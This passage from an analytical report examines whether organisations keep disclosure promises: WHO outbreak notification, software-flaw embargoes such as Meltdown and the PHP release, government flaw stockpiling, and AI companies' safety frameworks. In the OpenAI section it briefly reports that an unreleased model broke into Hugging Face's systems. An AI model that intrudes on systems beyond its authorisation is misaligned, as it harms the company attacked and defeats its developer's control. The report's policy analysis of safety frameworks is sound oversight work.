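Clearly, some reports are late because governments hid outbreaks to avoid this treatment. Besides China, Tanzania is the best-documented recent case. WHO rarely criticises governments publicly, but in September 2019 it criticised Tanzania's for withholding details about a suspected Ebola death. Then, in January 2025, WHO received reports from inside the country of a possible outbreak of Marburg virus, which is related to Ebola. It warned other states on the 13th and the public on the 14th. Tanzania's health minister replied that all the samples had tested negative, but on the 20th the president confirmed a case, with WHO's director-general beside her. The minister may have reported the earlier results honestly. Even so, WHO's power to use unofficial reports let it warn other states about a week before Tanzania confirmed the case.

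Other evidence points to bureaucracy. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021), a study requested by WHO, examined the offices that send the notices. Every state must have such an office, called a national focal point, and WHO must be able to reach it at all hours. The study drew on 25 long interviews and 105 survey responses, and found no evidence that anyone was breaking the rules on purpose.

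Many focal points said they needed approval before they could tell WHO anything. Officials in other ministries, often unfamiliar with the Regulations, checked the accuracy of the documents or considered what harm a notification might do. Some focal points lacked suitable communications technology or couldn't be reached around the clock. Half of the states surveyed had no plan to train the staff.

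This is useful evidence about how notices get stuck, but weak evidence that states don't conceal outbreaks. The respondents were government employees describing their own government's compliance to researchers working for WHO. One author worked for WHO's secretariat for the Regulations, and others had advised it. A focal point may also never learn of an outbreak that a provincial governor chose not to report. The study took place just before COVID-19, so it did not cover the most important case.

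The two explanations also overlap. When another ministry reviews a notice for its "potential adverse impact", it weighs lost trade against a legal duty that was supposed to be settled already. Officials there can delay the notice by asking for another document or waiting for a minister who is travelling, without lying or ordering a cover-up. The notice arrives late for the same reason it would have under deliberate concealment, but nobody is responsible. Both seem to have happened in Wuhan. After SARS, China had built an electronic system so that hospitals could report straight to the capital. But local officials in Wuhan told hospitals to clear cases with them first, according to *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed* (Myers, 2020).

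In many outbreaks, though, the longest delay comes before officials know there is an outbreak to report or hide. The DRC's 2026 Ebola outbreak is an extreme example. Genetic sequencing later indicated that it had begun in February. *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (Same Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reported that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and that laboratories first tested for the more common type of Ebola. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and the government declared the outbreak the same day, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026).

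The government moved quickly once it had a laboratory result, but Annex 2 doesn't require one. The deaths of four health workers in four days were both serious and unusual, which should have been enough to prompt a notice. In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), a Health Policy Watch column, Mukesh Kapila argues that a cluster of deaths among medical staff is the classic sign of a disease like Ebola, since malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients rather than the people treating them. He also criticises WHO for reacting slowly to the alert. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Conflict, unpaid health workers and the lack of an approved vaccine all contributed, so the late start does not explain the whole toll.

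*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) has the best statistics on delay, drawn from WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and the time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. So most of the remaining delay came before anyone had recognised the outbreak.

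The 2005 Regulations may not explain the improvement. Reporting had been getting faster since the 1990s, as the internet spread, and the study covers only about the first two years after the Regulations took effect. When the researchers analyzed WHO's six regions separately, only the Western Pacific showed a statistically significant improvement in discovery. WHO's records also don't include outbreaks that a government successfully hid, a limitation no study of this kind can avoid.

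### What the 2024 amendments changed

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations. They adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, and these changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The most visible change is a new, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, is overwhelming health systems and needs a coordinated response from many countries. Governments rejected a proposal for an earlier, milder alert, which might have let WHO act before it was sure.

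The amendments require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations across the whole government. This could speed up clearance if the authority is senior enough to overrule a trade ministry. But the amendments did not shorten the deadlines for assessing and reporting an outbreak, or give focal points the right to notify WHO without their superiors' permission.

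States still face no penalty for failing to report an outbreak. The United States and the European Union wanted a body that would press states to comply, but got a committee of all the parties that must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way and is meant to help countries learn from one another. The rules on travel and trade restrictions barely changed. A state harmed by another's restrictions could already ask for consultations, and WHO's director-general may now help arrange them.

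Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they only needed more time for parliamentary approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. The 2005 rules, including the duty to notify, still apply to all eleven. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change to the timetable, so the amendments were due to take effect there a year later than elsewhere.

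The amendments offer poorer countries more help, but this isn't quite a reward for reporting, because a country qualifies however late it reports an outbreak. WHO must now work to get vaccines, tests and treatments to countries that need them in an emergency, and a new financial mechanism is supposed to help pay for surveillance.

A separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, comes closest to rewarding countries for reporting outbreaks. Under its planned system for sharing pathogens, countries would supply samples and genetic sequences, and manufacturers would set aside part of their vaccines and medicines in return. Governments were still negotiating the details in July 2026 (WHO, 2026). Even if they finish, the system would not compensate a country for the flights and exports it loses by announcing an outbreak.

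## Do the finders of software flaws keep their disclosure promises?

Attackers, unlike diseases, can learn from published reports, so a researcher who publishes a software flaw before users have a fix may help criminals break in. But a researcher who stays silent leaves users exposed to any attacker who has found the same flaw independently. Security researchers have spent decades developing customs for this conflict. Thousands of flaws have tested those customs, whereas astronomers have had only a handful of candidate signals to test theirs.

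### From private report to publication

The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or group of volunteers that maintains the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix. Then the vendor releases the fix, and either the finder or the vendor publishes a description of the flaw so that users know why to install the fix.

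Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which had been helping finders and vendors coordinate for 30 years, told a US Senate committee that coordinated disclosure is largely a solved problem when it involves one researcher and one vendor (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He considered it unsolved for flaws that affect many vendors, because when one vendor releases a fix, it can put other vendors' users at risk until their fixes are ready.

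A finder can limit how long it waits for a fix by setting a deadline after which it will publish the flaw regardless. When a flaw affects many vendors, those involved usually agree on an embargo instead, and everyone who knows about the flaw stays silent until a set date. Only the finder has to keep a deadline, and it usually wants to publish anyway because publication brings researchers credit. But anyone who knows about an embargoed flaw can end the embargo by disclosing it early.

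### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The new team gave every vendor 90 days before it published a flaw.

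The deadline caused a public fight in January 2015. Project Zero had reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft, and the 90 days ran out on the 11th, two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix. Microsoft asked Google to wait, but Google published on schedule. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), a senior director called this a "gotcha" that customers might suffer for. It was the second time Project Zero had published a Microsoft flaw before the fix was out, and it did the same to Apple less than two weeks later, eWeek reported.

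Microsoft argued that attackers almost never exploit a privately reported flaw before the fix is out, and that they exploit flaws published without a fix far more often. Project Zero answers that it usually publishes only one of the flaws an attacker would need to combine, and that anyone able to build the rest of the attack probably didn't need its help. Neither argument settles whether those two days did any harm. But Google kept its promise to follow the rule it had announced, publishing after the deadline even though a company as large as Microsoft was objecting in public.

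A month later Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to a specific release date, which would have covered Microsoft's fix. Google made the change openly, for all vendors, and after publishing the disputed flaws, so it was not rewriting the rule to avoid an obligation.

Project Zero's latest count, from 29 July 2025, covers 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 with no fix available. It counts both groups of fixes as meeting the deadline, which gives 96.9%, but vendors fixed only about 85% within the original 90 days. Its totals also imply that it published about one flaw in six without a fix in the months before the grace period began.

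These numbers mostly measure how fast vendors work. A better measure of whether Project Zero keeps its promise is how often it extended a deadline, which it did in 10 of 2,103 cases. Most of these extensions were for unusually dangerous flaws. Attackers were already using four of them, which under Google's rules should have meant publication within seven days, but Project Zero took 23 to 101 days. Another four let attackers break into phones over the internet, and Project Zero waited 136 to 174 days to publish those. Project Zero has therefore kept to its deadline very reliably, except with some of the most dangerous flaws.

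Deadlines seem to make vendors faster. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and that another doubled how often it released security updates. But this is Google's evidence for its own policy, and some of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

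In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of making it (Willis, 2025). The notice names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The team hoped this would help companies that build on the affected software to prepare.

Project Zero then made a larger change because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that the team was finding several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Attackers can also now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so there is little point in withholding the details for another 30 days while users install the fix, as Project Zero had done since 2021. Under its policy of 13 November 2026, Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in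 February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

With the grace period gone, Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but it no longer has to determine this before publishing. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using or that others have made public, for vendors that ask for earlier publication, and occasionally for hardware. The change is gradual partly because vendors warned that if the limit fell to 30 days at once, some might decide they could never meet it and stop trying.

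Three days later Anthropic, another large finder of flaws, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It admitted that it had missed the old deadline for some serious flaws, which were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, without saying how many flaws were overdue or why it had not published them.

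By the test used so far, Anthropic broke its promise, though it admitted this itself and the delay may have protected people whose software had no fix. When a disclosure deadline passes, someone still has to publish the details.

### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of most modern processors that let one program read another's private data. Researchers, including one from Project Zero, reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. No chipmaker could fix them alone, because operating systems, web browsers and cloud services needed changes as well. The companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Project Zero did not publish at its 90-day deadline and waited 216 days, which remains its longest exception.

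The chipmakers decided whom to tell about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* reports on a 2018 panel where people from Google, Microsoft and the Linux software company Red Hat described how slowly the news spread.

| When | Who learned of the flaws, or joined the work |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team, 45 days late because the chipmakers assumed their colleague at Project Zero had told them |
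| Late October | The effort expands to web browsers, after Microsoft shows that they are vulnerable too |
| Early November | Chipmakers, researchers and a few large vendors meet in person for the first time |
| End of November | Red Hat |
| 3 January 2018 | CERT/CC and the public |

Thousands of people eventually knew the secret, and Microsoft's representative said he was shocked that it had lasted so long. The secret got out mainly because developers write Linux in public. Outsiders noticed large, hurried changes to the way Linux handled memory, and on 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why his company's chips did not need one of them. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January. Intel and Google confirmed the flaws the next day, six days before the agreed date.

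Many of the organisations that had to respond were hearing about the flaws for the first time. CERT/CC, which advises other organisations on security flaws, initially told people to replace their processors, then withdrew the advice. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Some updates caused new problems. Manion lists Intel updates that made computers unstable, a Windows update that stopped some machines from starting, and another that created a new vulnerability in Windows 7.

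Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", but thought the vendors had worried too much about leaks and told too few people. CERT/CC usually tells more organisations and accepts the extra risk of leaks. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had told. He also argued that an embargo should be shorter when more parties are involved. Microsoft had a programme that warned governments five days before a flaw became public, but the warning would have come too late in this case because the secret came out six days early.

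Intel handled the next major processor flaw, L1TF, better. In a message titled *Handling of embargoed security issues*, senior Linux developer Gleixner (2018) credits Intel with telling Linux developers reasonably early and letting everyone involved talk to each other. The developers set up an encrypted mailing list to work together in private. L1TF and its fixes became public together in August 2018. The following year, Linux's maintainers turned these arrangements into a written procedure for hardware flaws.

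### Has AI made embargoes pointless?

An embargo only makes sense if outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw before it ends. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* argues that they now find flaws too easily. Its author, a veteran of the field who writes under the pen name Jericho, has spent over 25 years collecting examples of researchers independently finding the same flaw. In 2009, at least six researchers separately found one Windows flaw. If thousands of people point similar AI tools at the same code, this should happen much more often. Anthropic says it is already seeing more such cases.

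Jericho also cites a company that got eight cheap models to spot a flaw Anthropic had publicised as a discovery by Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave the models only the relevant piece of code, which made the task much easier, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

His main example is Dirty Frag, a flaw in Linux that Hyunwoo Kim reported privately in spring 2026. The Linux developers' fix appeared in their public code during the embargo. An outsider saw it, worked out what flaw it fixed, and published a working attack on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. The outsider had never agreed to keep quiet, so he broke no promise. The Meltdown secret came out in roughly the same way, and people were reading fixes for clues to the flaws long before AI made it easier.

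A more serious break came in October 2026, and this time the company responsible belonged to the group coordinating the release. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server. The security firm Calif raised the alarm during an audit that formed part of an OpenAI programme, according to Barnes's *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026).

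That was in August. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that an earlier audit had found signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but that PHP's volunteers could not agree on a fix and the work stalled repeatedly. They didn't know that the flaw could let an attacker take over a server, but a deadline is supposed to prevent this kind of delay.

Close to 100 vendors prepared fixes for a joint release. After news began to leak, PHP's team moved the release up a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard, which supplies companies with secure versions of open-source software, published its fixed versions at 07:41.

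*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said his company had found the same flaw independently in one night, using an AI model and a basic prompt. He also said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that there had been only probing and attempts, with no confirmed attacks, and that Chainguard had acted without telling PHP's team. Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately.

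Whether attacks had begun depends on whether attempts count. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the release. When Greig asked about the PHP flaws for *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (2026), he found that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts attempts as "active exploitation" whether or not they succeed. By that definition, Lorenc had a point. Barnes objects that this standard could end any embargo, because somebody is always probing.

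Chainguard also had no right to release early. PHP's team had reserved that right for itself in case details leaked or attacks began, according to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. Chainguard therefore broke its promise, even if Lorenc sincerely believed that users were in danger.

Space Rogue (2026) made the most forceful defence of embargoes in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, after another embargo was broken in November, again by about six hours. He accepts that breaking an embargo can be right if attacks are under way or a vendor is hiding a dangerous flaw, but he thinks many companies do it for publicity. He argues that those who dislike an embargo should refuse to join it, and that companies that break their word should no longer be invited. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) similarly argues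 in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs a process based on trust, despite the speed of AI.

Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night, which suggests that it would not have stayed secret for another three months. But the embargo lasted long enough for dozens of vendors to prepare, and even after the fix came out, outside experts needed about four days to find working attacks. Two security companies announced successful attacks during that time and had to retract their claims. Embargoes of a few days or weeks therefore still seem useful, but keeping a flaw secret for seven months, as happened with Meltdown, would be very risky today. The threat of exclusion can deter members who want to be invited to future embargoes, but it can't stop an outsider from finding the flaw with a good AI model.

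### When governments keep flaws for themselves

Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and they have a reason never to report them, because an unfixed flaw is a way into a target's computers. The US government decides what to do with each flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means competing interests). It adopted the process in 2010 and kept the text secret until a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, forced it to release a redacted copy.

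The version that the White House published in November 2017 covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which alerts the other agencies within one business day. They then have five more business days to object to the finder's recommendation. If the agencies can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies votes, weighing the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public, to business and to relations with other countries. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

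EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, is the best-known test of this process. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Somebody stole the tool, and in August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

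On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Computers with the March fix were safe. The NSA's late warning had given users two months to install it, but many had not done so.

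Nobody outside the government can say whether it kept its promise. The process existed while the NSA was using EternalBlue, but there is no public record that the agency submitted the flaw for review. In 2014 the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, wrote that the process leaned towards disclosure. If the NSA never submitted EternalBlue, the promise was broken. But if the reviewers looked at it every year and kept it secret each time, they may have followed their rules exactly, because the rules let them weigh the danger and accept it. The verdict table has no row for a promise too loose for outsiders to check.

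The 2017 charter made the procedure public but left large gaps. It exempts flaws that the government obtained under agreements with outside suppliers. A deal with a supplier had already kept a flaw out of review in 2016, when the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone and said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. The government has since reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had kept in earlier years, but it did not say how many it was still keeping.

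The case for keeping flaws secret partly assumes that rivals seldom find the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 6% of a stockpile in a year. If AI has raised that rate as much as Anthropic and Silvanovich suggest, reviewing the stockpile once a year is probably too slow.

### Telling the state within hours

China's government hears about flaws much earlier. Since September 2021, companies that make software or hardware used in China have had to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, usually before there is a fix. Researchers must consult the authorities before publishing details of a flaw for which the vendor has no fix, and may not send unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

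In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free component used by a huge number of programs. He reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the component, as coordinated disclosure requires. The flaw became public on 9 December, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of it that day from someone other than Alibaba. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

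Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. It may not have broken the rule, because the regulation requires a product's maker to report within 48 hours but only encourages other finders to report. The penalty was modest, but it showed every Chinese company that it was expected to notify the ministry as well as the vendor, whatever the text required.

A duty to report software flaws quickly to the state is risky if the state also attacks computers. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws submitted to China's industry ministry can reach the country's main civilian intelligence service. They could not show which flaws Chinese hackers had obtained this way. Still, a vendor that complies promptly may be letting an attacker learn of a flaw several weeks before its own customers do.

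The European Union has tried to get early notice with less of this risk. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report only flaws that attackers are already using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

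The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so failed attempts like those against PHP would probably not trigger its deadline, although CISA counts them as exploitation. A vendor that wants to stay quiet therefore has some room to call an attack unproven.

More than 50 security experts objected to an early draft of the law in 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would end up with a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse or hackers could steal, as EternalBlue had been stolen. The final law lets a national response team delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons. The experts had also asked for a ban on governments using the reports for intelligence, but the law does not include one.

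## What have AI companies promised to do?

Unlike doctors, who do not create the outbreaks they report, an AI company that finds a dangerous capability built the model itself. It usually tests the model with its own staff, and it then applies a rule that it wrote. The exact wording of these rules therefore matters a great deal, as does who may interpret or change them.

### The Seoul commitments

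In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

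Four more companies joined later. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

METR also found that all twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, and eleven include protections against theft of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for halting deployment. All twelve have terms for updating the framework, but only eight have conditions for halting development. The four without such conditions are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

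A simple count also hides large differences in wording. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and it can't reduce the danger. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### OpenAI's first version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Testers would grade each model with and without its safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. Work to make a model safer could continue at any score.

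OpenAI included a worked example in which its staff discover a better way of prompting models and now expect the next model to reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and OpenAI stops training and developing that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk down to the high level. In this example, a forecast is enough to stop training before the dangerous model exists.

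The company also promised to hold safety drills at least once a year to practise its response to a fast-moving emergency. The drills would also test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture", which had been a problem for most of the promises in the earlier sections.

### Version 2 and the instruction to halt

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which took effect on 15 April 2025, has only two capability levels. A model with a High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A Critical model requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release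 it.

A model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in two ways. It might find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it might plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The 2023 definition required zero-day attacks "across all software projects". A model can now count as Critical without being able to break into everything, so this change made the promise stricter.

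Version 2 tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For a Critical capability in any of these areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This instruction is direct, but it leaves several things open. Version 2 does not define "further development", which could mean all training of the model or only training that makes it more capable. It also drops the 2023 exemption for safety work. OpenAI itself writes the standard that must be in place before development can resume. A separate passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do.

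The halt also applies only once a model has reached the threshold. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach it, version 2 calls for additional safeguards and "extreme caution", which is weaker than the 2023 example. Version 2 doesn't clearly state what happens if OpenAI can't rule out a Critical capability, although METR's template covers that case.

OpenAI weakened other promises too. In 2023 it promised that independent auditors would check its test results. Under version 2, it arranges outside testing if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. It also lowered the priority of the safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

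*AI Lab Watch*, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, reviewed version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The review found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had generally not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. The 2023 version had set a critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The critique argued that society could not cope with such a model even with advance warning.

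### Who decides at OpenAI

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. In 2023 OpenAI said it would consult the board about these appointments, but version 2 leaves this out.

The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are a real check only if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive just before a launch.

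The 2023 version also gave the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

### If a rival goes first

Version 2 has an escape clause that was not in the 2023 text. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

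These conditions are fairly demanding, and a public admission would be embarrassing, but no outsider has to agree that OpenAI has met the conditions. A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decision without anyone invoking the escape clause or announcing a change, because the advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it assesses safeguards for an ordinary release.

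### Which OpenAI text was in force in August 2026?

Two news articles are slightly misleading in describing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as mostly dating from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026; Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Version 2 had replaced the 2023 text sixteen months earlier. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, it used the 2025 definition, including the words "many hardened real-world critical systems" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A separate document on legal duties, published by OpenAI in May, left the Preparedness Framework in place.

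OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would "evolve" the framework. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wanted rules that covered monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. It gave no date for the new version, and no finished replacement seems to have appeared.

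In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. By 1 September it had designated Astra as its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had started the update by then but apparently not finished it. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation, but it had to apply a 2025 instruction that it had expected to replace with a more detailed one.

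### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise in the field is in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and required higher levels for more capable models. According to the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

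Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but relaxed some of the terms supporting it. Under the earlier version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at least at the level it had first considered, was less dangerous than it had thought, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

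On 14 May 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing is what one would expect if Anthropic had relaxed the standard because it would soon have to meet it.

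On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the general promise to pause. Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding measures, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone.

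It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if its contribution to AI research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make the same argument about its own efforts to contain the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

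Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing, so what remains of the promise mainly covers the easier cases. Anthropic also has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty favours the company, as it would not under METR's template. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

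A model also cannot trigger these promises by being good at hacking or designing weapons. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability would not have required a delay under this policy.

Anthropic writes that outside those two situations it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added an assurance of this kind in April 2026. Only a much narrower version of the 2023 promise therefore remains.

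Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead. The company must explain its reasoning in a public Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies continuing largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's risks with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

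Such a report could be as uncomfortable to publish as the admission in METR's escape clause, but it would not stop the work.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions. According to METR's comparison, the September version (3.0) covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. It includes harmful manipulation, which is similar to a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework five months earlier.

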